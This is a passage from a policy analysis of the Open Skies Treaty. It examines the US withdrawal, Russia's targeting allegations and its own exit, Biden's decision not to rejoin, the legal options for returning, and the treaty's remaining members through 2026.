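Those allies also relied on the old American aircraft. Graef found that only nine members had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Between 2002 and 2019, European states and Canada made 57 flights aboard the OC-135B, while Americans joined 89 flights on European aircraft over Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. But the OC-135B could fly more than 6,000 kilometres, and European aircraft such as the Swedish Saab 340 could fly less than 3,000, so most flights over Siberia from the airport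 at Ulan-Ude used the American aircraft. Commercial satellites could cover Siberia for the allies, but no Western observation aircraft other than the OC-135B could easily do so.

### The targeting allegation

Pompeo had also accused Russia of using its flights to choose targets for precision-guided conventional weapons. American officers had been raising related concerns for five years. In February 2015 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that he was "very concerned" about how the treaty was being applied, and offered to explain in a closed session. Admiral Cecil Haney, who led Strategic Command and its nuclear forces, was less concerned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015) quotes him as saying that the flights affected his command no more than they had since 2002.

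Both men sounded more worried a year later, after Russia applied on 22 February 2016 to fit a digital camera to its Tu-154 aircraft. According to Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016), Stewart testified that digital images and later processing gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports, and that he would "love to deny" it the flights. Haney warned in a letter to Congress, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee quotes, that the treaty had become "a critical component" of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. He was milder at a House hearing on 24 February, where he said he was concerned about Russia learning more about American infrastructure but respected the treaty for its transparency.

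Two other commanders disagreed about the danger when a congressman sent them the same written question after a hearing on 2 March 2016. The Federation of American Scientists compares their answers. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, feared that Russia might keep the raw digital data and later process it into sharper images than the treaty allowed. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's nuclear missile programme, saw no significant threat to nuclear forces. He wrote that the pictures resembled commercial satellite images and had "only incremental value" for Russia beyond its other sources.

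Benedict's view fits the public evidence better. Rand described a possible Russian violation of the treaty, not an actual one. According to Brookings, State Department and Joint Chiefs of Staff officials concluded that the new camera stayed within the rules and added no capability beyond the change from film. In September 2018, the United States briefly blocked certification of a newer Russian aircraft and its digital sensors before allowing it. The United States had monitors on board and its own set of the pictures, so it knew what Russia had photographed, though not how Russian analysts used the results.

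The administration offered no further public evidence in 2020. Ford told reporters he was "not at liberty" to explain the concern in detail. He conceded that such use was "not a violation per se" but called it deeply corrosive to trust. The treaty does not restrict how a country uses the pictures, and it allows crews to photograph civilian sites such as factories, airports and railways. Russia replied that American crews over its territory did not film only parks and beaches either. The former official's account of the railway flights supports this claim.

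Russian planners quite likely looked at the pictures, as any military would, but it is much less clear that they needed them to find targets. Leaving the treaty was also a poor remedy, because Russia already had pictures from 77 flights over the United States, and ports and power stations don't move. Russia could also still fly over American bases in Europe as long as it remained a member.

### Could the flights be both obsolete and dangerous?

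Critics accused the administration of contradicting itself by claiming both that anyone could download better pictures in seconds and that Russia was learning something dangerous from its flights. Bell and Wier had made a similar point about Stewart's testimony, arguing that Russia could apply the same digital processing to satellite pictures it bought.

The two claims could both be true. If Russia had much weaker satellites, the flights could have been valuable to Russia even if they were nearly useless to the United States. At the February 2016 hearing, Haney attributed Russia's interest in the flights to its "lack of overhead capability". Sokov writes that Russia's fleet of surveillance satellites was already shrinking in the years before 2002, and that this helped persuade Moscow that the treaty was useful. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials also warned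 that better cameras on the flights might make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites.

The Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump* (2020) takes the opposite view, stating without a source that Russian satellites took better pictures than the observation aircraft. Even if this is true, Haney's point could still hold, because a country can have a few very good satellites and still see a given place too rarely. The public evidence therefore points to a gap between American and Russian satellites, but it does not show how large the gap was or how much the flights helped fill it.

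But Russia's weaker satellites do not fully resolve the problem with the administration's argument. Billingslea was talking about commercial satellite pictures, not those from American spy satellites, and he considered them good enough for European allies that had few or no satellites of their own. If Estonia could use commercial pictures in place of the flights, Russia presumably could too, in which case the flights gave Moscow little. But if the flights gave Russia something important that it could not buy, they probably gave Estonia the same thing, and the allies stood to lose it.

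The administration could have answered that Washington can stop American companies from selling satellite pictures to Russia while making sure that allies get them. That would have made the two claims consistent, but allies' access to the replacement pictures would then have depended on the American government.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine tested both parts of this argument. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, commercial satellites photographed a new military camp in Crimea and armoured vehicles at a training ground near Voronezh. That November the American company Maxar published pictures of tanks and artillery at Yelnya in western Russia. By February 2022 its pictures also showed field hospitals in Belarus and a pontoon bridge there, close to the Ukrainian border.

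This case supports Billingslea's claim. Satellites could photograph the same camps repeatedly without notifying Russia or using up a quota. News organisations published the images within days, so governments did not have to wait for Washington to declassify anything. Opponents' dismissal of commercial pictures also proved a less serious problem than Vaddi had feared. The Kremlin mostly argued that troop movements on Russian soil were its own business, and denied that it planned to invade.

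Satellite pictures did not settle what Russia intended. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, acknowledged in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow, while the Americans had predicted an attack. Photographs from an aircraft would have left the same room for disagreement. Russia also attacked even though its preparations were publicly visible, and it is hard to see how a few more observation flights would have changed that decision.

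Ukraine's experience in March 2025 was less favourable to the case for satellites. Maxar confirmed on 7 March that the American government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a federal programme that shares commercial images it buys. This came a week after Trump's public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House and during a wider halt in American intelligence support. Washington restored the support after Ukraine agreed on 11 March to a proposed ceasefire.

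The suspension was short, and Ukraine still had other sources, including radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE. But it cut off a country at war from images that a private company had taken. Washington could not have used a political dispute to withdraw a member's right to Open Skies images. However, Russia could obstruct a treaty flight over its own territory, and Georgia's objection had stopped the regular flights for a year. A small country can reduce its dependence on Washington by buying from suppliers in several countries, provided it can afford them and arranges access before a crisis.

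## Why Washington stayed out and Moscow followed

Russia stayed in the treaty for almost thirteen months after the United States left. For about half of that time, its officials kept suggesting that it might remain, first if the Europeans gave certain guarantees and later if the Americans came back.

### Russia's complaint about the balance

Moscow had always seen the treaty as a bargain with the United States. In its *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021), the Russian Foreign Ministry called American participation "a major argument" for joining, because Washington had preached military transparency while being reluctant to open its own territory. After the American exit, Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. On 15 January 2021, the ministry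 accused the United States of leaving "under an artificial pretext" and destroying the balance of interests among the parties, in a statement reproduced in New Defence Order. Strategy's *Russia Withdraws from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

Russia's complaint was fair in principle, but its own figures suggest that it lost less in practice than it implied. The ministry counts 1,580 flights under the treaty, of which Russia made 646 and received 449. By Graef's count, only 77 Russian flights had gone over the United States, so about seven in eight had gone over countries that were staying in the treaty. Russia also no longer had to accept American flights, which had made up about two-fifths of those it received.

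Washington had seen allied pictures of Russia before it withdrew, and its own satellites took better ones anyway. After withdrawing, the United States could benefit from the flights without accepting any over its territory, so Russia's grievance was more about fairness than about secrecy.

### Two demands and a ten-day deadline

Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, presented Russia's terms on 12 November 2020, ten days before the American exit took effect. According to Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Lavrov wanted the other parties to make two legally binding promises:

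- not to pass data from flights over Russia to the United States
- not to close any part of their territory to Russian flights, even where there were American bases

Russia meanwhile stopped making flights and, citing Covid-19, introduced quarantine rules that made it practically impossible for foreign teams to fly on time. On 11 December it submitted a draft decision on both points to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which was due to discuss it on 25 January.

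But Russia did not wait for that meeting. On 17 December President Vladimir Putin told reporters that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and "make everything available to our US partners". In a diplomatic note five days later, the foreign ministry told the other parties that Russia would begin to withdraw unless they committed to the draft before 1 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep discussing the draft in the commission. On 15 January Russia announced that it was starting its domestic withdrawal procedures.

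The treaty already guaranteed flights over American bases in Europe, because it defines a host country's territory by sovereignty. An American air base in Germany counts as German territory, so it stayed open to Russian flights after the American exit. The Europeans would have given up little by confirming this, and Russia would have gained no new right.

The rules on data were less explicit. The treaty text published by the Government of Canada makes the data available to state parties and requires them to use it "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". This most naturally means that a party may not give images to a country that has left. But the treaty does not expressly forbid this, and it gives Russia no way to check what allies share in private. Russia therefore had good reason to ask for a clearer rule. The treaty lets the commission adjust some data-sharing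 arrangements by consensus, so the commission could probably have adopted such a rule without a formal amendment, which every party would have had to ratify.

Russia's ten-day deadline over Christmas is hard to explain as an attempt to reach a settlement, because the commission was going to discuss the same draft less than five weeks later. Putin's remark also suggests that he would not have trusted a written promise from NATO members, and Russia could not have verified one. The ministry later accused some countries of valuing "bloc discipline more than the interests of peace", but the sixteen governments had agreed to discuss the ultimatum's contents when they rejected it.

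Russia had probably not made a final decision to leave. In February 2021 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said Russia could "somehow adjust" its plans if Washington clearly signalled that it was ready to return. Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation in Vienna, told the commission on 22 February that the domestic procedures for withdrawal would be complete by summer and that the Americans had until then to decide. The ultimatum to the Europeans looks like a pretext for starting the process, but Moscow then used it to pressure Joe Biden.

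### Biden's decision

As a candidate in May 2020, Biden had called the American withdrawal "short-sighted" and warned that it would "increase the risks of miscalculation and conflict" (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies treaty*). But he never promised to rejoin, according to *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer 2021).

There were early signs that Biden might return to the treaty. He and Putin discussed it in their first telephone call, on 26 January 2021. He also nominated two of its advocates, Bonnie Jenkins and Alexandra Bell, to senior State Department posts. They had written the 2019 defence of the flights with Wier. Congress had ordered the new administration to report by 1 March on how it would replace the intelligence and military contacts lost with the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserve the Open Skies Treaty*, a statement by American,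 German and Russian experts, urged Washington to finish its review quickly and Moscow to pause its withdrawal in the meantime.

On 31 March, the State Department told allies and partners in a memo that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the "wrong message" and weaken the American position on arms control more broadly. Three days later the Air Force confirmed that it would retire both OC-135Bs. The State Department still said publicly that it had not made a final decision.

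On 27 May Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman told Ryabkov that the United States would not rejoin the treaty. A State Department spokesperson blamed "Russia's failure to take any actions to return to compliance". Russian officials called the decision a "political mistake", according to the Congressional Research Service. *Biden's grounding of Open Skies treaty is folly amid Russian tensions* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) argued that Biden could have saved the treaty but chose to let it die.

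Russia's violations only partly explain the decision not to rejoin, because Biden had criticised the exit a year earlier despite essentially the same violations. Rejoining was also harder than opposing the exit had been. By the spring of 2021 Biden would have had to find a legal way back and an aircraft, and defend the decision while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. He would also have been giving Moscow what it wanted while Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad was still in place. The administration could have offered to return in exchange for specific Russian steps, such as lifting that limit, but neither its memo nor its public explanation contained such an offer.

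Retiring the aircraft made an American return harder, but it was not the deciding factor. The first OC-135B flew to storage in Arizona in May and the second in June. The treaty allows a member to use another member's aircraft, so American crews could have borrowed one, though few European aircraft had the range for Siberia.

### The legal routes back

To rejoin, the United States would normally have needed the approval of two-thirds of the senators present in a new vote. Republicans held 50 of the 100 seats in early 2021, so if every senator voted, the treaty would have needed at least 17 Republican votes.

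Supporters of the treaty therefore looked for a way to rejoin without a new Senate vote. In his analysis for Krepon, David Koplow pointed to a theory by Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The Senate had consented to the treaty in August 1993 and had never revoked that consent, so under Galbraith's theory Biden could rely on it again.

Rademaker (2021), who had been an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, replied in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* that the Senate's consent lets a president ratify a treaty only once. Otherwise, he argued, a president could revive the 1955 defence treaty with Taiwan on his own and commit the United States to a possible war with China. By the same logic, he added, a president could reappoint a former cabinet secretary without a new confirmation vote.

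Galbraith (2021), in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, answered that presidents already leave treaties without asking the Senate, and that if they cannot rejoin the same way, a single president can permanently undo what two-thirds of the Senate approved. She thought a revival of the Taiwan treaty was very unlikely, and noted that the Constitution words its provisions on appointments and treaties differently. She knew of no case in which the United States had rejoined a treaty, but it had left and rejoined both UNESCO and the International Labour Organization without new action by Congress.

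Galbraith is persuasive about the balance of power, because a president who can only leave treaties threatens the Senate's work more than one who can also rejoin them. Her precedents are weaker, because Congress had approved membership of those two organisations by ordinary legislation, and a statute is easier to read as a standing permission than a Senate vote on one treaty. Biden would have been the first president to try rejoining a treaty on the strength of an earlier Senate vote, and he might have antagonised senators whose votes he needed for later treaties.

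Congress could also have authorised a return by ordinary law, as it did for the SALT I agreement on nuclear weapons in 1972. That would have needed simple majorities in both chambers, though in practice Senate rules usually require 60 votes. Rademaker expected senators to resist sharing their treaty power with the House. In 1997 the House passed a bill approving a change to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, but the Senate ignored the bill and held its own vote on the change.

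Biden could also have declared Trump's notice of withdrawal void on the grounds that it violated section 1234. He would then have had to reject the Justice Department's opinion and accept more congressional control over future withdrawals. The other parties had no obvious reason to accept the declaration. As Rademaker points out, it would have looked to them as if the United States had changed its mind after the deadline.

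None of these shortcuts could have guaranteed that the Consultative Commission in Vienna would readmit the United States. The treaty has no separate procedure for returning members, so the commission would have decided under the general rule on accession, and Russia could have blocked the application. Vladimir Yermakov, head of the Russian foreign ministry's arms control department, said in December 2020 that Moscow would not accept any special procedure to ease an American return. Peter Jones had already asked in the European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) whether the parties would have to renegotiate quotas and recertify American aircraft, which could take months.

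Moscow was asking Washington to return to the treaty while refusing to simplify the process for rejoining. It might have relented if Biden had applied to rejoin, but he never did.

### Russia's exit

Putin sent the withdrawal bill to parliament on 9 May 2021. The lower house passed it unanimously on 19 May, eight days before Sherman called Ryabkov with the American refusal, though the State Department's memo and the plan to retire the aircraft were already public. The upper house voted on 2 June, so Isachenkov's report that lawmakers endorsed the bill after the refusal is true only of that house.

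Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June. Three days later, according to Rammer, Ryabkov said, "There is no turning back." Russia notified the depositaries on 18 June, two days after Biden and Putin had met in Geneva. That day NATO urged Russia to use the six months before its exit to reconsider and return to full compliance. Ryabkov ruled out a reversal at the conference of the parties on 20 July, and Russia left the treaty on 18 December 2021.

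The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed only the United States and claimed that the treaty would now cover about 80% less territory. That figure seems too high. Russia and the United States together cover about 27 million square kilometres and the remaining members about 18 million, so the reduction was closer to 60%. Reaching 80% requires leaving out Canada and Greenland, which the treaty still covers. But few members have much interest in photographing northern Canada, so even 60% understates the damage.

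### The treaty without either power

The treaty lost its largest users but remained legally in force. In *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty*, published in February 2021 by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Jones found it "difficult to imagine how Open Skies can continue without these two members". Graef was slightly more hopeful, telling Rammer's readers in June that the other parties could probably save the treaty for now if Ukraine stayed committed. But he agreed that it lost its rationale without Russia.

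In October 2021, before Russia had left, the 32 remaining parties met to share out the flights for 2022. Some of them asked to fly over Russia, which refused because it would no longer be a member. They had not agreed on the quotas by the end of the year. If the parties cannot agree on a country's quotas within three weeks, the treaty keeps the previous year's distribution for that country, but this rule had not kept flights going in 2018.

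They were also short of aircraft. Graef lists eight countries with certified aircraft and sensors at the end of 2021:

| Country | Situation |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | had stopped flying |
| Canada and France | shared a single sensor pod |
| Sweden | would stop leasing its aircraft to others in 2022 |
| Hungary, Romania, Turkey, Ukraine | had certified aircraft |

Germany and Romania were having new aircraft certified. The German one, an Airbus A319, had photographed the floods in western Germany in July 2021, though not on a treaty flight. Proposals for the treaty's future included observation flights over the Arctic and sensors for environmental monitoring.

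A shortage of places worth observing was harder to fix. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, including more than half of Canada's, and NATO members do not conduct observation flights over one another. Graef expected Western interest to shift to Belarus and Ukraine, and possibly to Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Two months after Russia left the treaty, it invaded Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civilian traffic. Since Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, Belarus, Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina have been the only treaty members outside the alliance.

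Belarus had used Russian aircraft, and all the airfields the treaty designated for the two countries were in Russia. According to Rammer, Moscow dissolved its group with Belarus on 16 June 2021, and the Russian foreign ministry announced that Belarus would leave the treaty as well. Belarus stayed, but it planned neither to make nor to receive flights in 2022.

Belarus was still a member in October 2025, when Vasily Pavlov of its foreign ministry addressed the treaty's fifth review conference. According to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, he acknowledged that his country had no observation aircraft, suitable infrastructure or trained staff. He complained that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss leasing an aircraft, and that Western countries had closed their airspace to Belarus. The refusal is unsurprising, since Russia launched part of its invasion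 of Ukraine from Belarusian territory. Belarus has an interest in staying even if it never flies, because membership gives it a veto over the commission's decisions.

No other member has left since Russia did. In late November 2026, the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page still listed 32 parties and described monthly plenary meetings in Vienna.

### Talk of a revival

In November 2026 European diplomats told the *Financial Times* that their governments were ready to discuss reviving Open Skies with Russia, along with limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). The Europeans doubted that the talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi would achieve a breakthrough, but they wanted a say in decisions about European security. The Trump administration was reportedly trying to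 persuade Moscow to include them.

Moscow does not appear to have answered on Open Skies itself, and its comments on wider talks have been cool. In July Ryabkov dismissed European talk of dialogue as a diversion, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Рябков назвал отвлекающим манёвром слова лидеров ЕС о диалоге с Россией* (2026). RT's *Песков* (2026) reports that on 26 November Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said European replies to an invitation to Moscow had not yet brought clarity. In early December, Russia questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in arms control, according to Москва 24's *В России усомнились в целесообразности участия ОБСЕ в контроле над вооружениями* (2026).

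Even if Moscow agreed to return, any of the 32 members, including Ukraine and Georgia, could block its application. Moscow could once have used the same accession rule to block Washington's return.
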